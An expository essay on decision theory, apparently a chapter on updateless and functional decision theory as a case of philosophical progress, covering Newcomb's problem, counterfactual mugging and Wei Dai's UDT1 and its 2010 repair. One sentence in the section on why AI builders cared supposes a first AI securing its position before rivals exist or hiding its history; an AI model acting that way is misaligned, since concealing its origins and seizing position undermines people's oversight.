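# Updateless and functional decision theory as a case study in philosophical progress

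## Newcomb's problem and the ways to measure progress on it

Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Many of its modern disputes go back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the 1960s in which someone has predicted the agent's choice before the agent makes it. In 2009 a small group of researchers, most of them outside universities, began working on this puzzle and related ones. They worked in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people intend. They developed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses what looks best from the standpoint it held before its latest observation. Several formal results followed, and then functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent picks the output that would be best for its decision function to give everywhere that function is computed. By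 their own account, the researchers then largely stalled. Much of the argument took place in public, so the episode allows an unusually close look at whether work of this kind makes progress and how anyone could tell. These questions belong to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes it succeed.

### Two boxes and two theories

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from the mathematician David Kruskal at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. Alignment researchers call this predictor Omega.

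An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before leaving, Omega, whose past predictions were right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
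|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The *Newcomb's Problem* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the alignment community, adds stipulations to rule out side issues. Box A burns up if the agent leaves it, so nobody else gains from it. Omega never plays twice with the same person, so the agent has no reputation to build.

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column, whatever Omega predicted, so decision theorists say that it dominates. But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she should not study because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of dependence matters.

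On evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that would be the best news: the act with the highest expected value, conditional on performing it. Armendt gives in one line the formula that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. Writing S for each possible state of the world and U for the value of an outcome, it comes to this:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

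- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential decision theorist takes one box. (The calculation needs an agent who is not already certain what she will do, since nobody can condition on an act of probability zero.)

On causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects she expects to be best. Robert Stalnaker suggested a formula for this in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

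EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

Here A > S stands for "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". Nothing the agent does now can fill or empty box B, so the probability that it is full is some number p on either choice:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 for every value of p. Omega's accuracy doesn't enter the calculation, so the result would be the same with a perfect predictor. One-boxers reply that they end up richer, and two-boxers answer that Omega has chosen to reward irrationality. The encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's observation that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is.

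### The same program twice

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem does not depend on an impossible being. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives a further $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. As in Newcomb's problem, a prisoner can take the thousand for certain, and her choice has no causal effect on whether she gets the million. The only difference is that the million depends on a prediction of her choice in Newcomb's problem and on her partner's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis connected the two by pointing out that the best way to predict someone's choice is to build a replica of her, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. The replica could be made of flesh or be a pattern of bits in a computer. Another prisoner in the same position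 is also a replica, though a rough one.

A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose the agent thinks the prediction will be right with probability a if she takes the thousand and with probability b if she declines it. Under EDT, declining is worth b × $1,000,000 and taking is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so declining is better when the average of a and b exceeds 0.5005.

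Two copies of one deterministic program, running on identical inputs in separate rooms, are at the other extreme. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the same payoffs for a pair of perfect psychological twins. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent assumes that the probability of her twin cooperating is the same whatever she does, so she finds that defecting pays $1,000 more, and defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. EDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

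If both prisoners run identical programs, the two lopsided outcomes cannot occur unless one program malfunctions, and critics of CDT find it absurd to let those outcomes affect the decision. Lewis held that taking the thousand is rational however certain the prisoners are that they will decide alike, because each does better than she would have done by declining. The two sides disagree about what to hold constant when an agent imagines choosing differently. Lewis held the other prisoner's choice constant because the agent's choice cannot causally affect it. His opponents reply that if this program had produced a different output, the other copy would have produced it too.

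### The smoking lesion

These cases favor EDT. The standard case against it is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980). In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

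A CDT agent smokes, because smoking is worth $1,000 to her and doesn't change her chance of cancer. An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that she has the lesion. Let d be her probability of having the lesion given that she smokes, minus her probability of having it given that she refrains. The expected loss from smoking is then 0.98 × d × $1,000,000, which exceeds the $1,000 gain once d passes about 0.001. So a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make her give up a harmless pleasure, even though giving it up doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

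Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire, and once she has taken account of it, she learns nothing more about the lesion from the act of smoking. EDT then permits her to smoke. But the defence is a problem for anyone drawn to EDT because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows the beliefs and desires on which Omega based its prediction learns nothing more about the prediction from her own choice, so she takes both boxes. The defence also assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it can fail where the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does.

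The lesion and the boxes look alike in structure. In both, something beyond the agent's causal reach settles whether she gets the million, and then she chooses whether to take a sure thousand. Gibbard and Harper concluded that only two positions are consistent, two-boxing with smoking or one-boxing with abstaining. Yudkowsky had a thought experiment against this, which he and Soares retell. A CDT agent is offered two precommitments, each binding her in advance to a later choice. One binds her to take a single box and takes effect before Omega predicts. The other binds her never to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first, because it causes Omega to fill the box, and decline the second, because it causes nothing worth having. The two cases therefore differ by CDT's own standards. This difference shows where one might look for a rule that one-boxes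 and smokes, but it does not show that an agent without a precommitment should take one box. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole thought experiment and still take both.

### Why people planning to build AI cared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, was looking for such a rule. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI, where Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for electronic money, posted the first version of UDT the same year. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, worked at the institute. Yudkowsky and Soares list several academic forerunners, including the philosophers David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. Universities used the problem mainly to separate EDT from CDT, as the Alignment Forum's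 entry on *Newcomb's Problem* notes, while the institute's researchers wanted to know how a machine should decide.

Newcomb's problem is less exotic for a machine than for a person, because programs can have copies, and other programs can simulate them or read their code. The institute also expected an early AI to rewrite itself many times before reaching superhuman ability, which raised the question of what decision theory an agent would end up with if it could replace its own. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if agents that follow it would not want to replace it. CDT fails this test on Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's own choice. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent with the opportunity would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for Newcomb-like problems already under way.

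Yudkowsky argued that a machine would judge any repair to its decision theory by the theory it already had. He was answering the objection that nobody needed to solve the problem beforehand, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous could find and fix the flaws itself. He called the successor that a CDT agent would build "Son-of-CDT" and illustrated its weakness with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player predictably refuses anything under $9.99. A CDT agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It sees no causal path from its successor's design to the other player's policy, so it has no reason to build a successor that would hold out for more, and the successor takes the same loss.

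This argument holds only if there is a rival of the right kind that also knows enough about the CDT agent's origins to treat its successors the same way. A machine that arrived first might secure its position before any rival existed, or hide its history. Yudkowsky granted that a first AI confined to a narrow task could probably run on CDT, but he thought its designers would still need the better theory to know what to confine.

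He had a second reason for not leaving the matter to the machine. In 2012 he wrote that he distrusted any plan to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders could not answer. He thought such questions were hard because nobody knows which procedure would yield the answer. Dai, by contrast, preferred an AI that did philosophy well and worked out decision theory for itself, but he feared that it would do philosophy badly. It might, for instance, weaken its own bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit itself first to a one-sided deal. Others around the institute did not expect anyone to install CDT in an AI by mistake. They took the strange verdicts of both standard theories as a sign that people misunderstood something basic about decisions, and they wanted to find out what it was.

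### Four yardsticks

Whether any of this was progress depends on what counts as progress in philosophy. Yafeng Shan has argued that philosophy does not need the concept, while *Why philosophy needs a concept of progress* (Norton 2023) defends its usefulness. Four candidate measures of progress matter here.

One way to measure progress is by agreement among experts. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers measures it by "collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions and uses the hard sciences as his benchmark. Convergence over a period is the increase in agreement on the questions that were big when it began. Philosophy does poorly by this measure. In a 2009 survey that asked professional philosophers thirty questions, including Newcomb's problem, the leading answer got less than 60% on 23 of them. By contrast, of the 23 problems that David Hilbert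 set mathematicians in 1900, about ten have solutions that everyone accepts and seven more have partial ones. Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always rest on a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. Agreement matters to him because a divided community does not collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do. But agreement is an imperfect sign of progress, since experts can converge on an error. *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a January 2026 paper from the Aristotelian Society, notes that some philosophers respond to the lack of consensus by denying that knowing the answers was a primary goal.

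Another measure is the number of problems solved. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar defends what he calls reasonable optimism: philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems, and we should expect them to solve reasonably many more. This depends largely on how one counts problems. Stoljar holds that many problems consist of three theses that cannot all be true, one of which sets a limit on what there is or what one may reasonably believe, and that philosophers usually solve them by giving up the limit. Descartes's argument that mind is distinct from matter relied on equating matter with extension in space. Nobody now accepts that equation, so Descartes's problem is solved, and people who still argue about consciousness are arguing about a successor problem. Stoljar points out that historians and scientists face successor problems too, and nobody denies that they make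 progress.

Newcomb's problem fits the pattern with a little adjustment. The three claims that cannot all be true are these: only the causal effects of an act bear on whether to perform it, Omega's prediction is not among those effects, and the prediction bears on whether to take one box. Causal decision theorists reject the last claim, and their opponents reject the first. A solution in Stoljar's sense would give good grounds for rejecting one of the three, whether or not everyone agreed. Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, doubted that progress could be measured only by counting solved problems, and argued that there can be progress even if some problems have no solution.

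Lasting formal results are a firmer measure of progress, because a proof can compel agreement where an ordinary argument cannot. Chalmers lists Lewis's proof that conditional probabilities are not probabilities of conditionals among the things philosophers have settled, and the two formulas above differ in which of these quantities they use. But a theorem can leave the question that prompted it unanswered. In 1999 James Joyce proved a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. The theorem yields EDT on one reading of the probabilities and CDT on another, so both camps can use it and the dispute continues. In Chalmers's terms, getting from the mathematics to a philosophical conclusion takes a bridging premise, which is often as controversial as the conclusion.

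The remaining way to measure progress is by better questions, along with the distinctions and examples that make them possible. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton had borrowed four accounts of progress from the philosophy of science, based on closeness to the truth, problem-solving, knowledge and understanding. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues build on the understanding account in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* They argue that philosophy progresses when it puts people in a position to understand more, which means representing more accurately or more fully how phenomena depend on one another. A new question or a counterexample can do that without settling anything. Chalmers agrees that such gains are progress, but he thinks that turning to them because philosophers have not found answers somewhat lowers the field's ambitions.

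These measures can give different results for the same piece of work. Nozick's 1969 article brought no agreement and solved no problem, but attempts to answer it led to causal decision theory. Chalmers counts all of these gains as forms of progress. Dellsén and colleagues object that a list of forms alone gives no way to weigh one against another, so it can't be used to judge which of two episodes achieved more.

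## The first updateless theory, 2009

In August 2009, Wei Dai posted a theory on LessWrong that combined two ideas already under discussion there. Gary Drescher and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that an agent's choice is the output of a computation, which may run in several places at once. Vladimir Nesov had been arguing for months that an agent should choose from the standpoint it held before its latest observation.

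### Choosing as a computation

In his book *Good and Real*, the AI researcher Drescher had defended the possibility of choice in a fully determined universe. He gave a short version of the argument in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk at that year's Singularity Summit. In a simulated world whose program settles every event in advance, an agent can still work out that moving right would bring it fruit and moving left would take it over a cliff, and move right because of that comparison. On Drescher's account, choosing consists of running such a comparison, so the agent really chooses even though the result was already fixed, just as a computer really adds even though the sum was already fixed.

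Drescher argued that agents can sensibly act for the sake of things they cannot cause. In his example, a past state of a deterministic universe has property P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand now. This causes nothing in the past, but it would be foolish to keep his hand down for that reason. Drescher saw Omega's prediction in Newcomb's problem in the same way. He also applied the reasoning to a version with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills the large box only if the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand behind. He argued that an agent who sees the million should still take only that box, because agents who would take both never see it. He conceded that this was shockingly counterintuitive and that he had no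 formal theory of the "would be if" relation it depends on.

Yudkowsky had a more formal version, timeless decision theory (TDT), but by mid-2009 he had not published it. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), posted that July, he wrote that setting it out would take a long series of posts, which wasn't his priority unless someone let him do a PhD on it. Dai gave this delay as a reason for developing his own theory. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published an outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, and therefore the output of every other copy or simulation of that computation.

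Yudkowsky's argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer inspected both completely before they left Earth but has not done the multiplication. He represented the situation as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Under the standard rules for such graphs, if neither of two events causes the other and the observer knows everything about their common origin, learning about one should give her no further information about the other. Yet if she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky inferred that the graph needs another node, standing for the result of the multiplication itself, with arrows to both displays.

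A TDT agent includes a node of this kind for the output of its own decision computation. To work out the consequences of a choice, it sets that node's value, cuts the arrows leading into it and recalculates everything downstream. Yudkowsky took this method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A CDT agent applies the same method to its physical act, which leaves Omega's prediction unchanged. In the TDT graph, the act and the prediction are both downstream of the output, so they change together, and the agent takes one box. The smoking lesion is not downstream of the output, so the choice does not affect it, and the agent smokes.

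The theory also covers Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which CDT and EDT both do badly. A selfish driver who reads faces extremely well finds a selfish traveler dying in the desert and offers a ride to town for $100 on arrival. Once in town, a CDT or EDT agent would have no reason to pay, so the driver, who sees this, leaves it to die. A TDT agent in town would reason that if its computation had returned "don't pay", the driver would have left it behind. It would therefore pay, and because the driver can see this, it gets the ride.

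Drescher wondered whether the theory simply assumed its author's preferred answer by making all the copies change together. Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that anyone who uses causal graphs needs the extra node to model the calculators. This is a good answer about beliefs, but a causal decision theorist can accept the node and still perform the surgery on the physical act, because the calculator example shows only how to predict two displays, not what a chooser controls. To support the further claim about control, Yudkowsky appealed to the results that TDT agents end up richer and have no wish to rewrite themselves. He admitted that he had no general method for drawing the graphs. His full-length paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, followed in 2010.

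### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) had already described a case that TDT could not handle. Omega, which never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent will never meet Omega again and will gain nothing by paying.

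Before the toss, being an agent that pays looks like an excellent bet:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that refuses to pay has expected winnings of zero. Anyone who heard about the game in advance would want to commit to paying, for example by signing a contract that imposes a $1,000 fine for refusing. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches that quantum mechanics might allow, so that versions of the agent that collect the $10,000 are too rare to matter.

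Paying here is harder to defend than taking one box, because the agent that pays Omega knows it will leave $100 poorer, while the one-boxer expects to leave with a million dollars. One commenter argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays when asked had better pay when asked. Another invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent has probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33.

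Nesov's defenders answered that the agent in the story has met Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega. But this answer uses the meeting to update the odds, which an updateless agent doesn't do. It decides whether to pay based on how likely it thought each being was at the start.

Yudkowsky restated the mugging in his July post, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, as a problem he couldn't solve. He was sure that the agent should pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, but he couldn't derive this answer from his own theory. In the hitchhiker case, a TDT agent recalculates the driver's decision because that decision depends on the agent's computation. The coin toss doesn't depend on the agent's computation, so a TDT agent takes the result as given, sees that paying would gain it nothing, and keeps its money. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted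 to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but had no good formal way of saying so. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT also refuse to pay, and TDT's answer is seemingly undefined.

### The puzzles Dai wanted one theory to handle

Dai came to the subject from anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people should conclude from being particular observers in a particular place. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a 1997 post of his on copying and probability, a 2001 post called "no need for anthropic reasoning" and a 2002 post proposing a framework for multiverse decision theory.

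Sleeping Beauty is a standard puzzle in this area. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake her once if it lands heads. If it lands tails they wake her twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Some philosophers say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of a half, and others say a third. After trying many answers to such puzzles and finding none satisfactory, Dai decided to sidestep them. An agent has to know what to do, and it might be able to work that out from the probabilities it held before the experiment, without deciding how likely heads is now.

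The absent-minded driver, a puzzle from economics, shows how updating can leave an agent worse off. A driver will pass two identical exits and, at either one, cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest when p is 2/3. Suppose she adopts this plan, reaches an exit and updates. She reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so she gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. When she redoes the calculation with that figure, the best p is only 1/3. She has learned only what she expected to learn, yet she now wants to drop her plan. Economists dispute whether she should update in this way, but a driver who never updates keeps to 2/3 without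 having to settle the dispute.

Dai's early attempts at such a theory were complicated, partly because he added machinery to make his agent defect against its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. He had noticed that the agent would otherwise cooperate, and conventional wisdom held that rational agents defect. He dropped the machinery after Yudkowsky suggested that cooperating could be rational. He also saw that his old idea applied to Nesov's mugging, and he began looking for one simple formulation that would cover all the problems then known. In 2012 he published a list of the problems that had motivated the theory. Besides the puzzles already described, it includes how minds that can copy themselves should make decisions, how to decide if all possible worlds exist, and how to reason about mathematical facts nobody has worked out.

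### How UDT1 works

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can access its own source code, S, and an input, X, a bit string containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output, Y. The question is what S should be, so "run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y.

Dai first considered what would follow if S returned one output rather than another. Any program that calls S with input X will receive that output and run accordingly. The choice also affects programs that never call S but use another subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or the first bit of it. Dai called these effects the logical consequences of the choice. To include the physical world, he treated the universe as a program that contains S.

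The first version of the theory, UDT1, then works as follows:

1. The designer gives the agent a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each is a way the universe might be.
2. The designer also gives it a utility function, U, which assigns a value to each combination of ways those programs might run. Dai called the record of one program's run its execution history.
3. When input X arrives, the agent considers each possible output Y. A "mathematical intuition" subroutine estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on X.
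4. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put this into a formula. Writing E for a combination of execution histories and M for the mathematical intuition, the value of returning Y on input X is:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

For each X and Y, M gives every combination the probability that it would happen if S answered X with Y, and these probabilities add up to one. They are not conditional on the agent having received X, so the agent never rules out the programs in which it sees something else. X matters only because it determines which calls to S will receive the output.

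In Newcomb's problem, the universe-program runs S, or something equivalent to it, twice with the same input, once when Omega makes its prediction and once when the agent faces the boxes. Returning "one box" affects both runs, so the agent gets the million. The smoking lesion is harder to handle. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, argues that if the lesion makes people smoke without changing what they want, it must do so by tampering with their source code. An agent that is deciding what its code should be can disregard the tampering, so it smokes. One reader liked the explanation overall but thought this part seemed like cheating. The complaint is fair, because this description of the problem removes the correlation that makes it difficult before the agent starts to calculate.

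### The coin program

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a short program with the sides of the coin swapped, so that Omega asks for the money on heads. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. With a perfect predictor the agent's final balances are:

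| Output of S on "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent gives each side of the coin a weight of one half, both before and after it receives the input "heads", so it pays. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor, because paying $100 on heads is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favorable prediction on tails by more than one percentage point.

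An agent that updates first raises the probability of heads to one and that of tails to zero when it sees "heads". The column with the $10,100 then no longer counts. The remaining choice is between $0 and $100, so the agent refuses to pay. Omega can predict this, so the agent finishes with $100 whichever way the coin lands. AlephNeil described the difference as one between maximizing expected utility after conditioning on the evidence and maximizing it without conditioning.

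Giving up the update is not enough by itself. An agent could still give each side of the coin a weight of one half but count only the physical effects of its present act. It would also refuse to pay, because handing over $100 on heads does not physically change what it receives on tails. To pay, the agent must also treat Omega's prediction as depending on the output of its own computation, an idea Dai shared with Drescher and Yudkowsky.

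Yudkowsky had posted the mugging as an unsolved problem on July 20, and Dai posted a procedure that pays on August 13. Yudkowsky congratulated him on possibly having solved it. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating, but Nesov thought it was hardly new, just ordinary maximization of expected value applied to a whole strategy instead of a single decision. For people who already believed that the agent should pay, this was an unusually clear case of a solved problem, because someone had published the problem beforehand and said what a solution had to do. People who think it irrational to give up $100 for nothing would instead regard Dai's procedure as a precise description of irrational behavior.

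### Updating without an update

Dai's second example shows that a theory that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and a program draws them one at a time in one of the 10! possible orders. Before each draw, it calls S with the colors drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball will be red. The program then adds to the score the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, or of one minus that probability if it is white. These logarithms are never positive, so scores closer to zero are better.

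Suppose the only ball drawn so far was red. S's output for this input affects the score only in the half of the orders that begin with red. The agent can ignore the other half, because S never receives this input in them. Among the orders that begin with red, the next ball is red in four out of nine. Under a logarithmic score the best forecast is the true proportion, so S returns 4/9. A Bayesian who had updated on the first ball would make the same forecast. In Dai's sample run the forecasts begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429, each equal to the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left. The total score is about −7.98 for every order, because this forecaster in effect gives equal probability to each of the 252 possible sequences of colors.

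The example also shows that the two methods agree when the agent's output on an input affects only the histories in which that input arrives, because ignoring the other histories then has the same effect as ruling them out. The coin program doesn't meet this condition, because the output for "heads" changes what happens on tails. Dai returned to the point that November in a post about Paolo Ghirardato's axioms, which are necessary and sufficient for an agent to behave like a Bayesian who updates. Counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver both violate one of the axioms.

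The methods can also give different results about the size of a population. Yudkowsky imagined waking in a red room after a coin toss. If the coin landed tails, this is the only room. If it landed heads, there are also a googolplex of green rooms, each holding a copy of the same person. A UDT1 agent acts as if the odds were even, because exactly one copy receives the input "red" whichever way the coin lands. Many people would instead take the red room as overwhelming evidence for tails, since on heads nearly every copy wakes in a green one. Yudkowsky found the UDT1 result very hard to accept, though he thought he might have to unless somebody produced a simpler algorithm that also paid in the mugging.

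### What the post left open

Dai acknowledged two gaps in the theory. One was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but has not yet computed. In the coin program, the agent has to read Omega's prediction function and judge how its result would vary with the agent's own answer. The mathematical intuition subroutine is supposed to supply that judgment, but Dai did not say how it works. UDT1 therefore leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. McAllister's formula doesn't solve it either, since it requires only that M supply probabilities. Dai also described maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. In 2010 he found another flaw, in the way UDT1 picks an output for each input separately.

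The other gap was how to translate human preferences into a form UDT1 could use. People care about things like their friends and their health, whereas a UDT1 agent has preferences about the execution histories of programs. Unless someone converts the human preferences into the agent's terms without losing anything, the agent will optimize the wrong features of the world.

Dai recommended assuming by default that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, which made both tasks harder. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed this idea and calls the collection of all such structures the Level IV multiverse. Dai argued that nobody can rule this out, and that people might care about mathematical structures directly even if it is false. An agent built on this assumption would have preferences about all of mathematics and would try to improve whichever parts depended on its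 decisions. Its mathematical intuition would have to work in every domain, and its designers would have to extend vague human preferences to every structure.

The two worked examples don't need the assumption that all mathematical structures exist, since each involves a single short program, and AlephNeil explained the theory with simple game trees. But the assumption affects how reasonable it seems to pay Omega. Nesov had specified his coin so that very few branches of the quantum multiverse would contain a winner. If the assumption is true, though, there is also a universe where the coin fell the other way, and an agent that pays is giving up $100 so that someone very like it can have $10,000. Drescher thought that giving up money in such cases was easier to justify when the other outcome was physically real. Someone who believes in only one universe would be paying for the sake of an outcome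 that never happened.

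## A flaw in the first version and its repair, 2010

In 2010 Dai found a simple problem that his own theory, UDT1, could not solve. He had often described UDT1 as finding the best policy, a complete rule for what to do on each possible observation, and then following it. But the procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* chose an output only for the input the agent had received. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best policy, as he recalled in the comments on *UDT1.01*, a later Alignment Forum post about the theory's history.

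### Two copies with different numbers

Dai published the counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total payout.

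There are four ways this can go. Writing copy 1's choice first, AB and BA are worth $20 in total, and AA and BB are worth nothing. The UDT1 formula of McAllister, Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), where M is the mathematical intuition, gives copy 1's options these values:

- EU(A) = M(1, A, AB) × $20
- EU(B) = M(1, B, BA) × $20

The first probability is the chance that copy 2 returns B if copy 1 returns A, and the second is the chance that copy 2 returns A if copy 1 returns B. The two options differ only in name, so an intuition with no basis for favoring either will make these probabilities equal. Both options are worth $10 if the probabilities are one half and $20 if they are 1, so each copy faces a tie either way. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing. If each tosses a coin, they differ only half the time.

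In Newcomb's problem, a single output determines both the choice and the prediction. Here the two copies receive different inputs and need to give different outputs. Neither copy can work out which letter to pick just from knowing that its choice is correlated with the other's.

### Choosing the whole policy

Dai called the repaired theory UDT1.1. When an input arrives, the agent sets it aside, compares every policy it could be following, selects the best, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input. McAllister writes a policy as a function f from inputs to outputs. The mathematical intuition now takes a whole policy where it used to take one input and one output:

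EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). The choice of f* doesn't depend on X, so the agent has to find f* only once.

| Policy | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on 1, A on 2 | AA | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | AB | $20 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | BA | $20 |
| B on 1, B on 2 | BB | $0 |

The two middle rows still tie, but this is now harmless because both copies compare the same four policies and break the tie by the same rule. If the rule is alphabetical, both select "A on 1, B on 2", and each collects $10.

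One reader objected that a copy that has already seen the number 1 can't choose what to do on seeing 2. McAllister replied that the input stays in storage, unread, until the program has picked a policy. The agent doesn't need to bind itself in advance, because its program already runs in that order.

McAllister also questioned whether the repair was necessary. A designer could give UDT1 a mathematical intuition under which copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Each copy would then value one option at $20 and the other at nothing, so they would coordinate. Nesov called this cheating, because a designer who can write the intuition by hand can make UDT1 do anything, including the worst thing possible. McAllister replied that the intuition could be required to meet three general conditions. Its forecasts must be certain, the forecast for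 the output the agent chooses must come true, and the forecast for the other output must match what would happen if that output alone changed. Only two intuitions meet all three conditions. Both lead to the $20 payoff, but one produces AB and the other BA, so the designer still has to pick one, which amounts to choosing the policy for the agent.

The flaw can also arise without ties. *UDT1.01* treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in a game who all want the same thing. In such a game, each player can be making the best reply to the others while the group does badly. Suppose the two copies get $10 if both stay where they are, $20 if both move, and nothing if only one moves. If each thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the other will stay, both stay. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and has both copies move.

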